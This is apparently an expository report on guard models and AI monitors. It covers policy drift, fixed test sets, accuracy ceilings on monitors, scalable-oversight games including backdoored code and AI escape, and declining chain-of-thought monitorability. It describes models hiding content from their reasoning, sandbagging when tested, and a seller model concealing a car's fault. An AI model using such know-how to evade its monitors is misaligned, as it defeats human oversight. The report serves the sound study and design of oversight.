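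A 1974 law on employee benefits shows how this can happen. One clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. It attracted little notice, because insurers ran most plans and pooled the risks of many firms. Companies then rushed to finance their own plans, and the exemption covered far more people without any change in its wording. Employers who liked the result only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was much easier than passing a new law. Hacker therefore argues that drift is often deliberate, even when it looks like an accident.

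Officials who honoured the exemption were applying the text correctly, so an audit that compared their decisions with the written rule would have found nothing wrong. But the text no longer served its original purpose as well as it once had. The same can happen to a guard when users find a harmful activity that the policy doesn't mention.

Hacker expects drift where a policy leaves little discretion to the people who carry it out and is hard to revise formally. By the same reasoning, fixed-taxonomy guards should be especially prone to drift, because their boundary does not change until developers retrain them. A policy-reading guard is easier to revise, but someone first has to notice that the cases have changed.

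A guard can also become less accurate on new kinds of cases, even when the written policy still fits them. Developers built DynaGuard for conversations, but operators now also want guards to judge agents that send documents and change records. *AdaGuard* reports that DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version correctly judged 80 percent of the conversations in its own test set, but only 64 percent of the cases in a set made up largely of agent records. It caught a similar share of violations in both sets, 69 and 73 percent, but the share of compliant cases it wrongly flagged rose from 9 to 45 percent. The two sets also have different policies, and DynaGuard's training resembled the first set, so the new kind of case may not explain the whole difference.

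### Measuring drift with a fixed set of cases

If a guard suddenly flags twice as many messages, users may be behaving worse or the guard may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem for model judges. It tests its method by replacing a judge with a smaller model and, separately, by telling the same judge to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure between two. A simple way to tell the explanations apart is to test the guard repeatedly on the same set of cases, where a change in its verdicts cannot come from a change in users' behavior.

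Suppose an operator collects 100 violations and 100 compliant cases, and several people who know the policy agree on how to classify each one. The operator runs the guard on all 200, then installs a new version and runs it on the same cases.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed, out of 100 | 10 | 18 |
| Compliant cases flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

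Accuracy hasn't changed, but the guard has become much more lenient. The operator can see this only by splitting the errors by direction.

Some verdicts would have changed even without the update, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Weng and colleagues measure this by running an identical prompt three times. They then subtract the share of verdicts that change between those runs from the share that change after an edit to the policy. If 20 of the operator's 200 verdicts changed after the update and 6 usually change between identical runs, the update accounts for about 14. The direction of the changes also helps distinguish the update's effect from random variation. If 18 of the 20 went from "violation" to "allowed", the split would be hard to attribute to chance. Were both directions equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 2,500 such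 updates.

Recording whether each case is clear or borderline also helps. When Weng and colleagues reworded policies without changing their meaning, 18 to 43 percent of the verdicts that changed were on clear cases. A few reversals on borderline cases may be tolerable, but a reversal on a clear case suggests that the guard is responding to something other than the rule.

The set has to be large enough to reveal the change the operator wants to detect. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five version changes, while the smallest took about 100. Verdicts carry less information than scores, so a guard needs more cases. If an update alters 5 percent of verdicts, a set of 20 cases will show no change 36 percent of the time, while a set of 200 will show ten changes on average.

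The cases should also resemble the guard's ordinary work. Zhang and Yang first compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 48 selected proposals, and the two versions disagreed about the cut-off in 12.5 percent of them, compared with 33 percent in the larger pool. The small set correctly revealed a change but badly understated its size.

An operator who rents a model may not know when to rerun the set of cases, because a provider can change the model without changing its name. Sunkavalli therefore had every judge rescore 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge failed the check completely because its provider had withdrawn access partway through the study. Rerunning the cases on a schedule, as well as after every known update, catches unannounced changes.

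When the policy changes, the operator has to update the agreed answers before running the test. Suppose a shop lifts its ban on promising refunds, and 40 of the 200 cases depended on that ban. The guard should change its verdicts on only those 40. If it still flags 30 of them, it is enforcing the old rule. If it changes its verdicts on 15 of the other 160, well above its usual variation, the edit has had side effects.

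The people who agree on the answers can drift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people who grade a model's outputs revise their criteria as they go, because grading is partly how they work out what the criteria are. If the operator's experts reverse an answer a year later, the guard may look worse even though it hasn't changed. Recording the date and reason for each answer helps the operator tell a new interpretation of the policy from a change in the guard.

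A fixed set of 200 test cases cannot reveal a change in the cases the guard handles, because the guard will give roughly the same verdicts on the set however much its real work has changed. For example, a guard might judge 98 percent of familiar cases correctly and 70 percent of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar share grows from 2 to 20 percent, its real accuracy will fall from 97 to 92 percent, while its score on the fixed set stays the same. The operator therefore also needs people to judge a fresh random sample of recent cases. The operator can add some of these to the set, as long as the old cases stay in it for comparison.

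## Monitors that are weaker than the systems they watch

A fresh sample of cases is useful only if whoever judges it can recognise a violation. Food inspectors usually can, because they understand how a kitchen works about as well as the people who run it. A tax agent may not understand a fund whose lawyers spent months designing its structure, and a small model may not follow what a frontier model is doing. Such an enforcer can fail because it lacks evidence of the violation, the knowledge to recognise that evidence, or a procedure for using what it knows.

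American audits of large partnerships show all of these problems. A partnership passes its profits and losses on to its partners, which may themselves be partnerships with partners of their own. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, interviewed tax agents for *Large Partnerships* (2014). The agents had trouble identifying which entity in such a chain had produced income or a loss, and what business purpose a partnership served, so they could not always tell a real business from a tax shelter. They sometimes needed months just to identify the partner representing the partnership in the audit.

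The GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) reports that the tax service had audited fewer than 0.5 percent of large partnerships a year since 2007. Between 2010 and 2018, more than 80 percent of its audits ended without any change to the return, about twice the rate for large corporations. If agents find every violation, about 20 percent of the audited partnerships broke the rules, but if they find one violation in three, about 60 percent did. The audit results alone can't show which estimate is closer. The Gujarat regulator also had poor information, but its inspectors could measure a factory's pollution directly.

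### The most that one transcript allows

Researchers can distinguish the errors an AI monitor makes because evidence is missing from those caused by its own failings. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) does this with a limit on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of violations a monitor catches and the share of compliant cases it passes. A monitor that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 50 percent.

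Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers, and a software fault sometimes makes it answer one customer with another's private data. A customer asks for the delivery address on file. A reply that gives a blood type, "O+", is clearly wrong, but if the reply gives a plausible address, nobody who reads only the reply can tell whether it belongs to this customer or to someone else.

Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. P₀(A) is the share of compliant transcripts in that set, and P₁(A) is the share of violating ones. The monitor passes P₀(A) of the compliant cases and catches 1 − P₁(A) of the violations, so its balanced accuracy is

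½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set of transcripts. It is 0 if compliant and violating transcripts look exactly alike, and 1 if they never overlap. No monitor can therefore have a balanced accuracy above

½ + ½TV.

A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly the transcripts that are more common among compliant cases than violating ones. Xu notes that the inequality is a standard result in statistics. It holds however intelligent the monitor is, because it depends only on what the transcripts contain.

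If 60 percent of leaks show the wrong kind of data and the rest show a plausible address, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6 and the highest possible accuracy is 80 percent. The best possible monitor passes every compliant reply and catches 60 percent of the leaks. A monitor that scores 65 percent therefore loses 20 points to missing evidence and 15 to its own errors.

Xu divides the monitor's own failings into a lack of knowledge and a failure to use it. Suppose some leaks show an internal code that only someone familiar with the company's records would recognise as the wrong kind of data. A monitor that passes every compliant reply could then reach 65 percent like this:

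| What the leaked reply shows | Leaks, out of 100 | Result | Points of balanced accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible address | 40 | Missed | 20 |
| An unfamiliar internal code | 20 | Missed | 10 |
| A blood type | 10 | Missed | 5 |
| A blood type | 30 | Caught | 0 |

A more capable monitor might recognise the internal codes, and a better procedure might catch the ten blood types it overlooked. Neither would help with the 40 plausible addresses, for which the operator has to show the monitor other information, such as the customer's own record.

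### Nine models and an obvious leak

Xu tested nine models on replies like these, covering 40 kinds of personal data. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu could set TV at any level from 0 to 1 by mixing plausible leaks with leaks of the wrong kind of data.

When every leak looked plausible, all nine models scored about 50 percent, which was the best possible score. When every leak showed the wrong kind of data, the best possible score was 100 percent, and a 20-line program reached it by checking whether each value belonged to the requested field. The models averaged 60.9 percent, and the best scored 70 percent.

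Xu then added one instruction telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested on both versions, the average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, closing 61 percent of the gap to the ceiling. On the plausible leaks, the instruction left the average at about 50 percent, as the limit requires.

Another test shows how a lack of knowledge limits monitors. This time every leaked value came from the right field, but was a particular value that never appeared in compliant replies. TV was again 1, so a monitor that knew which value to look for could have scored 100 percent. The models averaged 49.8 percent, and the 20-line program did no better, because neither could tell from an address that a researcher had chosen it to mark a leak.

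Xu concludes that most of the shortfall on the obvious leaks had little to do with capability, since the models could do the check once someone specified it. But the added instruction also clarified the rule. Originally, the monitor only had to judge whether a session was "safe to release", and a model might reasonably have taken a blood type in an address field for a harmless mistake. According to the new instruction, such a value came from another customer's data and the monitor should block it. Some of the 61 percent may reflect a vague rule rather than a missing procedure. In either case, the operator could fix the problem by changing the instructions.

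The models' scores also showed no clear relation to their general capability, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The models Xu names are all old by now, and current models may well notice a blood type in an address field without a hint, so the 60.9 percent is weak evidence of how a new monitor would perform. The ceiling still applies to any monitor, and any monitor can still be compared with a simple program that has the same evidence.

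Such a test is easy to build incorrectly. Two frontier models had approved an earlier version in which plausible leaks were supposed to be indistinguishable from compliant replies. Xu then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by picking large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's own findings. In the final version, a random draw decides which of two values belongs to the customer, which guarantees that the value itself provides no clue about which reply is the leak.

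### Evidence from a second run

A monitor can often get the missing evidence by running the request again after the operator changes the other customers' data. If the stated address changes too, the reply depended on data it should not have used. Xu tested this on the plausible leaks, with and without a rule requiring the monitor to compare the two values and block the reply if they differed.

| Balanced accuracy, percent | Without the rule | With the rule |
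|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Two actual runs | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| One transcript and the customer's true data (six models) | 68.2 | 100.0 |

When the monitor had only one transcript, the rule required it to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess among the four possible values. The models mostly repeated the value they had just seen, and more reasoning about one transcript could not replace the second run.

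The table also shows that models often fail to use evidence when they have no rule for applying it. One model had the customer's true data but not the rule, and scored 49 percent. All six models that received both made no mistakes, so the comparison was well within their ability. A later section considers whether checklists help human inspectors in a similar way.

When the evidence could not settle a case, the models seldom answered that they could not verify the reply. Xu offered them this option, which was the correct answer for every plausible leak, and they chose it 12.6 percent of the time. Otherwise they defaulted to verdicts that no operator had chosen. The small Llama model approved 98 percent of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the compliant replies.

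A second run uses at least as much computing as the first, and the operator still has to decide what to compare. Models reword their answers from one run to the next, so flagging every difference raises many false alarms. In one test, monitors that compared only the requested value flagged 0.9 percent of compliant replies but caught just 1.4 percent of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4 percent of those leaks but flagged 75.7 percent of compliant replies. Comparing only the requested value raises far fewer false alarms, but it enforces a narrower rule than the written one.

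The method worked less evenly on a different rule. Xu tested whether monitors could detect *sycophancy*, in which an assistant's answer follows the user's opinion instead of the facts. If the user is right, detecting this requires a second run in which the user takes the opposite view. With both runs and a comparison rule, the models averaged 83.9 percent, and individual scores ranged from 50 to 100 percent. GPT-4o scored 99 percent without the rule and 89 percent with it, so a prescribed procedure can make a model perform worse if it already has a good procedure of its own.

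Detecting other violations, such as a model doing worse on purpose when it believes someone is testing it, also requires comparing runs. Xu did not test these violations, and a second run may be less informative if the model can tell that the run is a test.

### When the watched model gets stronger

The leaks in Xu's experiment came from a fault, and nobody was trying to hide them. A capable opponent could affect what evidence the monitor sees, so the difference in ability between the two might matter more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the idea that weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

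They had models play games against one another and gave each model two Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess: one for how well it plays as the monitor and one for how well it plays as the monitor's opponent. The difference between two ratings predicts who wins, as with the weights that Buyl and colleagues gave to principles, and here every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The monitor wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 percent of the time when its rating is 200 points lower, and 9 percent of the time when it is 400 points lower.

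Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, measured by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. They describe the relation with a line that is flat at both ends and rises in between. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its rating rises steadily with ability, at a rate that depends on the game and the role. Past a second, higher level, more ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

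| Game | The monitor's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the hidden killer among them | Both sides improve, monitors faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, opponents do not |

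The gap in general ability therefore does not determine the result by itself. In the debate game, a more persuasive debater did not make the judge's task harder, since the opposing debater could be just as persuasive. The code game looks worse for monitors because stronger opponents more often managed to produce a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding one.

An operator can also divide a large gap into smaller steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, the final model might be 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, with each point of ability adding one point to a model's rating, whether it is supervising or being supervised.

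| Chance that every step succeeds | Game that favours neither side | Game that favours the monitor by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 400 points | 9% | 50% |
| Two steps of 200 points | 6% | 58% |
| Three steps of 133 points | 3% | 56% |

Extra steps help only if the game favours the monitor, and even then too many steps reduce the chance of success. For their four games at a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best number of steps would give success rates of 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50 percent that a judge would get by tossing a coin.

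These percentages are rough guides at best. They depend on the assumptions that the fitted lines continue beyond the tested models and that each step is independent of the others. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they played the opponent because they were instructed to. An escape story narrated by another model also differs greatly from real supervision. The more durable finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so an operator may be able to choose a form of supervision that favours the monitor.

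Engels and colleagues found that more capable models usually made better monitors, while Xu found no clear relation. These results are compatible because Xu gave every model the same evidence of one simple kind of violation, and most of the models' difficulty disappeared when they learned what to look for. In a game such as Mafia, villagers need ability to work out which remarks are suspicious. Missing evidence may also partly explain the flat upper end of the rating line, because a monitor that already makes full use of a transcript can't do better by being more capable.

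A weak model may also fail to act on a warning. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated over a used car with a failing transmission, and the seller had instructions to conceal the fault. A monitor with about 2 billion parameters read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment. The researchers checked 60 warnings and found that 50 were justified.

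With these warnings, a buyer with 27 billion parameters walked away from a seller with 235 billion in 41 percent of negotiations, up from about 8 percent. A 2-billion-parameter buyer facing the same seller still accepted a deal more often than not, and many of the prices were well above what the car was worth, given that it needed a repair costing about $6,000. The study covered one scenario and checked only the warnings the monitor gave, not the concealment it missed. But it suggests that an operator should look at what happens after a warning as well as at the monitor's accuracy, because a correct warning may change very little if a weak model or an overworked person receives it.

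### What written reasoning can add

The used-car monitor could read what the seller was thinking, which a buyer of a real car cannot do. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. This gives a monitor more evidence, which can raise the maximum accuracy it can reach. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to this reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues acknowledge in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading the chain of thought, like every other known method of oversight, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

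Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derived a limit on how much written reasoning can help. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. Both try to predict some property of the final output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning is at most

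√(2I),

where I is the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 if the reasoning reveals nothing new about the property, and for a yes-or-no question it is at most one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units that the formula uses.

If I is 0.005, the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points, and if I is 0.02, at most 20. A monitor that reads only the prompt can get a yes-or-no question right at least half the time by choosing the likelier answer, so the reasoning can never add more than 50 points. The formula's limit reaches 50 points when I is 0.125, less than a fifth of I's maximum, and is of no use above that. A low I therefore means that no monitor can gain much from the reasoning, but a high I doesn't mean that a particular monitor will.

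Reasoning can also reveal a lot about the output without revealing the property the monitor is checking for. A model might write that it will solve a problem with a short Python program. This helps a monitor predict what the program will look like, but not whether it cheats. Anwar and colleagues show that a link between reasoning and output is necessary for the reasoning to help a monitor, but not sufficient.

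A real monitor falls short of the ideal one for two reasons. It may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the output, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. Or it may understand what the model will do but misjudge whether this breaks the rule, which they call *elicitation error*. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, because these models have little ability to write reasoning that only the models themselves can interpret. Xu's result is consistent with this, since one sentence about what to check removed most of the shortfall.

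A copy of the watched model would interpret the model's reasoning exactly as the model itself does, so there would be no information gap. But the copy would also tend to share the original's mistakes about the rule, and an operator who distrusts the original has little reason to trust the copy. A weaker monitor from another developer may therefore be the better choice, even if it understands less.

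### Less of the reasoning is visible

Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. In a May 2026 report based on interviews with 25 experts, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it expected oversight to weaken unless somebody intervened (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

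One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. AISI gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

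A second property is a model's lack of control over what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this as reassuring, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning shows is easier to monitor. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the models left content out because the researchers told them to, and AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

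General progress seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. A model can also gain more control over its reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, and through training on text written by other models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and calls on all the leading developers to publish their own measurements. Better text prediction is a central aim of initial training, so a developer can't easily avoid this effect without giving up some capability.

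Both measures are indirect, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in practice. But more direct tests also show a decline. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline for its Gemini 4 Argon.

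Because of Xu's limit, a better monitor can't make up for all of this. Suppose that TV is 0.4 when a monitor sees only a model's actions and 0.8 when it also sees the reasoning. The ceilings are then 70 and 90 percent. If a new version of the model writes no reasoning in half of its transcripts, whether or not they contain a violation, TV falls to 0.6 and the ceiling to 80 percent. Even with the best monitor, an operator would lose those 10 points and would need other evidence to recover them, for example from second runs or from the model's internal activity.

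AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to conceal or that takes long reasoning to carry out. Forty minutes of a student's work is little compared with the agents' longest tasks, many of which would take a skilled person a day or more, so a model probably still has to write down a good part of its reasoning on them. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

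Developers may be able to reverse some of this loss of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had taught the model to satisfy a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The method needs no examples of violations and no monitor, so it does not teach the model what a particular monitor looks for. But it rewards information about the output in general, not specifically the information about violations that an operator needs. The extra reasoning could describe the Python program in more detail without mentioning that it cheats.

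## Fitting rules and procedures to a limited enforcer

An operator who can't make a monitor more capable or give it better evidence can still make its job easier. The operator can simplify the rule, add a checklist, use ordinary software to check exact conditions, or have the monitor pass difficult cases to a better judge. Each of these has drawbacks, and some help much less than people expected.

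### How detailed a rule should be

A rule that distinguishes toxic waste from mild waste can charge polluters more for the toxic kind. *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow 1995) weighs this benefit against the effort people spend working out how a detailed rule applies to them before they act, and the effort courts spend applying it afterwards. Some people will decide that the rule isn't worth learning.

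Suppose half of the factories in a region discharge a toxic chemical that does $100 of harm, and the other half discharge a mild one that does $20. Under a simple rule, every factory pays $60, the average. Under a detailed rule, a factory pays either $100 or $20, but it has to test its waste to find out which. The value of the test depends on how much the factory gains by discharging.

| Gain from discharging | Average profit without a test | Average profit with a free test | Most the factory would pay for the test |
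|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 (does not discharge) | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $50 | $0 (does not discharge) | $15 | $15 |
| $90 | $30 (discharges) | $35 | $5 |

If the test costs $10, only the middle factory will buy it. A rule can therefore be worth having even if few people learn it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) gives the example of detailed rules about routes for hazardous substances. Most drivers can ignore them, as long as the ones who regularly carry such substances learn them.

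An enforcer can't ignore the details in this way. It has to classify every case it judges, including cases where the distinction didn't affect anyone's behaviour, because it can't tell in advance which those are. It also makes mistakes. If inspectors misclassify waste 15 percent of the time, the middle factory would pay at most $9 for the test, because it would sometimes be charged $100 for mild waste. If inspectors classified waste at random, the test would be worth nothing. Kaplow points out that the law might then almost as well drop the distinction.

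The next comparison, which uses invented numbers for illustration and is not part of Kaplow's model, extends this idea to an enforcer's mistakes. A rule *misfits* a case if applying it correctly gives a result its writers did not want. A detailed rule misfits fewer cases, but a weak enforcer misapplies it more often.

| Percent of cases | Detailed rule | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule misfits | 2 | 8 |
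| A weak enforcer misapplies it | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong results with the weak enforcer | 13 to 17 | 4 to 12 |
| A strong enforcer misapplies it | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong results with the strong enforcer | 0 to 4 | 7 to 9 |

The totals are ranges because two mistakes can cancel out. If the rule wrongly forbids something and the enforcer wrongly allows it, the result is right by accident. The two rules' ranges don't overlap for either enforcer, so the simple rule is better for the weak enforcer and the detailed rule is better for the strong one. If we ignore cancellations, the added detail removes 6 points of misfit, so it helps only if it adds fewer than 6 points of misapplication. It adds 11 for the weak enforcer and 1 for the strong one.

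An operator who drafts a policy with a frontier model and then gives it to a small guard could therefore choose a rule that is too detailed. The guards that Zhang and colleagues tested resemble the weak enforcer, since they handled independent rules fairly well but failed almost completely when the policy had exceptions.

The comparison treats all errors alike, which favours simple rules. A simple rule's errors may all affect the same group of people, and an appeal won't help them if the reviewer applies the same rule. Simple rules can also be easier to evade. Kaplow notes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax rules, so some complexity may be unavoidable.

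*The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, favours simple rules partly because officials have limited knowledge and mixed motives. Epstein suggests, for instance, judging conduct by its outcome instead of by the care someone took. For an AI assistant, that could mean replacing "take reasonable care with personal data" with "never reveal another customer's data". But a simply worded rule like this may still be hard to enforce, because a monitor that reads only one transcript often can't tell whose address it contains.

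There is less evidence on how much complexity harms real agencies. *Complexity in public policy*, a paper from the early 2000s by the Australia Institute think tank, cites complex rules as the cause of an estimated one million mistakes in four months at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. That number alone doesn't show how many of the mistakes simpler rules would have prevented, because an agency that pays so many people would make some mistakes under any rules.

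### A checklist for food inspectors

An agency that needs a long rule can try to help its staff remember it, for example with a checklist. Checklists became popular largely because of their use in surgery. In a study of eight hospitals, the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent after they introduced one. The checklist may not have caused all of the improvement, because the hospitals had applied to take part and their staff also received training and data on past failures.

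*Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) provides a cleaner test of a checklist's effect, using a natural experiment in Seattle and King County. Before 2005, the county's food inspectors wrote down whatever violations they noticed. A new form then required them to mark every critical item, such as whether food was safe and unadulterated, as in or out of compliance. They still had to rely on memory for less serious items.

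The county had revised much of its health code at the same time, so Ho and colleagues kept only 15 violations whose content had stayed the same. They followed 37 inspectors through 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009. If the checklist worked, citations for critical items should have risen relative to those for other items, whereas cleaner restaurants or stricter inspectors should have changed citations for both.

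Citation rates did not rise after the change. Inspectors cited the average critical item in 1.2 percent of inspections before it and 1.1 percent after. For less serious items, the rate went from 4.4 to 4.2 percent. For a typical item, the study's confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. A rise of 0.7 points would be large for an item cited in only 1 percent of inspections, but the underlying regression is more precise than this interval suggests, and it implies that the odds of a citation are unlikely to have risen by more than about 14 percent.

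Inspectors could also have found many more violations. They cited hand-washing violations in 3 percent of inspections, while federal inspectors observed them in 76 percent of their own visits.

One of the 15 violations did change markedly. The county reclassified its rule that all food workers need safety training from "noncritical" to "critical", moved it from near the end of the form to second place, and added it to the checklist. Citations rose from 7.5 to 11.0 percent of inspections. Ho and colleagues attribute the increase to the rule's new prominence, because the checklist had no visible effect on the other critical items. That is plausible, but it rests on a single rule for which several things changed at once.

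The extra citations may not have made food safer. The evidence is mixed on whether training every worker improves hygiene, and none of the six other large American metropolitan areas with this requirement treats it as critical. An agency can apparently draw inspectors' attention to a rule by making it more prominent, but it may choose the wrong rule.

Checklists might still help elsewhere. The county's inspectors were experienced, perhaps set in their ways, and had no training in using the checklist, so new inspectors might benefit more. Ho and colleagues recommend shorter forms that concentrate on the greatest risks. They doubt that inspectors often read the federal model food code, which grew from 21 pages in 1934 to 698 in 2009. In a separate project, inspectors used a shortened form in more than 400 inspections, and it worked well for both speed and agreement between inspectors.

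### Why a similar instruction helped models

Xu's monitors improved greatly when they were instructed to check that a value suited the requested field. Though it looks like a one-item checklist, this instruction gave them a test they had not been using and explained what a failure meant. King County's form mostly listed rules that experienced inspectors already knew, without explaining how to find violations. The inspector who told colleagues to take the meat slicer apart gave them advice much closer to Xu's instruction.

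The work involved in checking may also matter. A model already has the value in its input, so comparing it with the field takes very little extra work. An inspector has to open fridges and measure temperatures, and a checklist provides no extra time for this. An inspector in a hurry can also mark an item as compliant after a quick look.

Nobody seems to have tested these explanations directly. Researchers could give some inspectors a list of rules and others a list of specific tests, then do the same with monitors. If the content of the instructions explains the difference, the specific tests should help both inspectors and monitors, and the list of rules should help neither much.

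Until then, operators have some reason to write instructions as tests. "Block the reply if it gives a blood type when the customer asked for an address" gives a monitor more guidance than "check for privacy violations". The monitor may overlook violations that the test doesn't cover, but an operator can reduce this risk by keeping the general rule alongside the test and adding new tests when audits find other kinds of violation.

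### How much of the policy to supply

A guard also needs the right part of the policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies guards that predict the consequences of an agent's action before the agent takes it. In one experiment, models read records of computer office work and simulated household tasks, then predicted whether the current action or a later one would break a safety rule. Some models received the full policy for the task. Others received rules extracted from a separate set of examples or, for household tasks only, general safety advice.

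Models given the extracted rules or general advice could be highly accurate overall and still miss many risky actions or name the wrong rule, especially in the household tasks. Most actions were harmless, so a model could score well by rarely predicting a risk. The full policy sometimes helped models catch more risks and identify the right rule, even when it did not give the highest accuracy.

These results are a reason to give a guard the actual rules for its task instead of a general summary. They don't show that it should always get the whole policy, because Zhao and colleagues varied the kind of text, not its length. An operator can supply only the relevant rules, as *SingGuard* allows. A shorter list contains fewer distracting rules, and the order of the rules, which affected some guards' accuracy in the *LPG* tests, may matter less.

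However, a shorter list helps only if it contains the right rule. Suppose a guard catches 85 percent of violations when it reads the whole policy, 92 percent when it reads only the relevant part, and none when the relevant part is missing. The selection then has to include the relevant part in more than 92 percent of cases (85/92) to catch more violations than reading the whole policy would. An operator may achieve this easily when each task has its own rules, but not when a single conversation could involve privacy, fraud and medical advice.

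### Separate classifiers

An operator can also turn the policy into several narrower checks. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) did this in *Policy-as-Prompt* for two business applications, one for human resources and one for computer security. A language model searched the design documents for rules and sorted them into allowed and forbidden inputs and outputs. The system then turned the rules and some examples into instructions for two classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the application's replies. The request classifier in the human resources application allowed "Update my address on Workday" but blocked a message that contained a real street address.

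The search for rules missed many of them. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53 percent of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human resources application and 19 percent of those for the security application. The other models in the published comparison found between 3 and 18 percent. These models are old, and newer ones would probably find more. But even a perfect classifier won't enforce a rule that is missing from its instructions.

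The security engineers deployed both sets of instructions with minimal changes. They may have found it easier to correct the rules in front of them than to notice missing ones. A reviewer has to read the original documents as well as the instructions to find omissions.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the classifier. GPT-4o classified 73 percent of human resources requests correctly, compared with 66 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 40 percent for one with 1 billion. Kholkar and Ahuja consider the best result useful for a first line of defence that sends ambiguous cases to people, though it still means that more than a quarter of the requests in the test were misclassified.

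Checking each rule separately can also reduce accuracy. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested six models on 225 requests and nine policies, such as a ban on asking for session cookies. In one version, the models judged all nine policies together. In a second, they answered a separate question about each policy. In a third, each separate question was whether the request was associated with the forbidden action. A model was right if it cleared a compliant request or named the one policy that a request broke.

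| Accuracy, percent | All policies together | Separate questions | Separate questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.1 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8 | 26.7 | 36.4 |
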